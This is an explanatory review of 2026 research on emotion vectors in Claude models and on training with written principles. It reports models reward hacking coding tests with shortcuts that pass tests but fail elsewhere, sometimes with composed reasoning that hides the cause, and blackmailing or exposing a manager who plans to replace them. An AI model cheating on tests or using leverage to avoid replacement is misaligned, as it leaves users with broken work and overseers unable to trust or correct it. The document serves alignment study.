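*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a steering signal, from a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They then recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories.

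The vector for an emotion is the model's average activity on stories about that emotion minus the average across all the emotions. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, and the stories about desperation averaged (0.9, 0.2) while all the stories together averaged (0.5, 0.2), the "desperate" vector would be (0.4, 0). The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

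The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In one test, a user reports taking a painkiller, and only the size of the dose changes between prompts. As the dose becomes dangerous, activity rises along the "afraid" vector and falls along the "calm" vector.

To steer the model, the researchers add an emotion vector to its activity:

$$h' = h + s\,\bar n\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activity for a token in a given layer, $v$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the typical length of an activity vector in that layer, and $s$ is the strength. A strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activity vector.

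Sofroniew and colleagues used this method to change the model's preferences. They took 64 activities, asked the model to choose between two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then added an emotion vector to the words describing half of the activities and repeated the choices.

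The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the more strongly a vector's activation without steering had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. General disruption of the network would not produce this pattern.

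The model made these choices only by answering questions and did not carry out the activities. Adding a vector to an activity's description might also change what the model takes the activity to be, not just how much it favours it. Evidence from tasks the model performs is therefore more important.

### Cheating without a trace

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes coding tasks that no honest solution can complete. In one, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution is too slow, but the lists in the tests share a pattern that allows a shortcut, which passes the tests but fails on other lists.

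Activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. On a set of similar tasks, steering the model with the "desperate" vector made cheating more common, and steering it with the "calm" vector made cheating less common.

Reducing "calm" also increased cheating, and the change was visible in the model's text, which included outbursts in capital letters and remarks about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the signal that was changing the behaviour. Anthropic similarly found awareness of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8's activity when the model's reasoning did not mention one.

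The "desperate" vector had a similar effect in a fictional office, where the model learns that a manager plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. Adding "desperate" increased the rate and adding "calm" reduced it. A moderate amount of "angry" also increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

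Desperation works here as a steering signal rather than a represented goal. It made cheating more likely in one setting and blackmail in another. The goal of passing the tests came from the task, while desperation affected which methods the model would use. It also resembles a drive, because it grew as the model's efforts failed and subsided when they succeeded.

The emotion vectors only partly resemble a drive, which belongs to the agent and lasts until something meets the need. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. The "desperate" vector also became active when the model read a desperate email from somebody else. They found no persistent activity that stores Claude's own emotional state, although the model can use the activity from earlier tokens.

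A rival explanation is that the vector changes the character the model portrays. A model trained on human writing can predict that a desperate person is more likely to cut corners, so adding the vector might work like adding "you are desperate" to the prompt. The vector would still steer behaviour, but through the model's knowledge of people instead of a separate system for motivation. Anthropic accepts much of this account and compares the model to a method actor. The study does not address whether the model feels anything.

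### Training with written principles

Developers cannot write a rule for every situation, so some of them train models on general principles and hope that the models will apply them to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic does this with its constitution. The training has three parts:

- Before learning to hold conversations, the model trains on artificial documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well.
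- It then trains on conversations in which the assistant gives careful answers that fit the constitution.
- Finally, reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour in a varied set of situations.

Kutasov and colleagues measured the effects of several parts of this process using scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one set of experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training:

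| Extra training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | 1 |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1 |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same decision but explain it differently. Giving reasons reduced harmful choices much more than only showing the right action. The advice in the last row had a similar effect with far less data, even though the user faces the dilemma and the assistant takes no action.

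To produce this advice, Claude drafted answers and then rewrote them using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, training on the advice reduced harmful choices only to 19 per cent. This suggests that the written principles contribute a lot to the reduction, but a second draft might have improved the answers even without them. A fairer test would compare these rewrites with ones made without the constitution.

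Documents and stories also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure how much the stories' effect depends on their particular content, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

They also turned the same documents into questions and answers. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better, perhaps because a model learns most of its facts from ordinary text.

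The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. However, Kutasov and colleagues do not believe the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. They think developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### When reward and principles disagree

The most direct way to measure what written principles add is to change the principles and keep the later training the same. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this by first training models on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their documents described different specs.

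*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect but also found it fragile. In its invented world, a model assigns ships to trade routes. One version of each model was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same ship.

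The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of their models, on cases where the two motives conflicted. The charter version followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit version chose profit in 92 per cent of cases. The documents had determined how each version interpreted the same examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The charter version followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. The reverse change reduced the profit version's rate from 92 to 46 per cent.

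The behavioural selection model helps to explain why so few examples matter. A profit motive fits all 8,192 examples, whereas the charter fits only 8,028. Those 8,028 fit both motives and so give no reason to prefer either, which means only the other 164 count against the charter.

The change also made the model less willing to follow the charter as the price rose. Before the change, the charter version chose the ship that the charter required even when that ship was much more expensive. In conversation, however, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a model's account of its principles is a poor guide to its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had found that models with a better memory of the constitution also blackmailed less, but that link evidently depends on the rest of the training.

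A further experiment tested whether models would apply rules they had only read about. The later examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Reading about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without examples.

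Early results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are also discouraging. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly.

These findings do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour that its constitution also supports, whereas Baines and colleagues used tasks where the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the reward favoured neither motive. Reading about the charter raised a Gemma 4 model's rate of following it by 34 percentage points when the model learned from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from reward without written reasoning. Baines and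 colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway. This is the reverse of what happened in Anthropic's coding tasks, where a signal changed the behaviour without appearing in the text.
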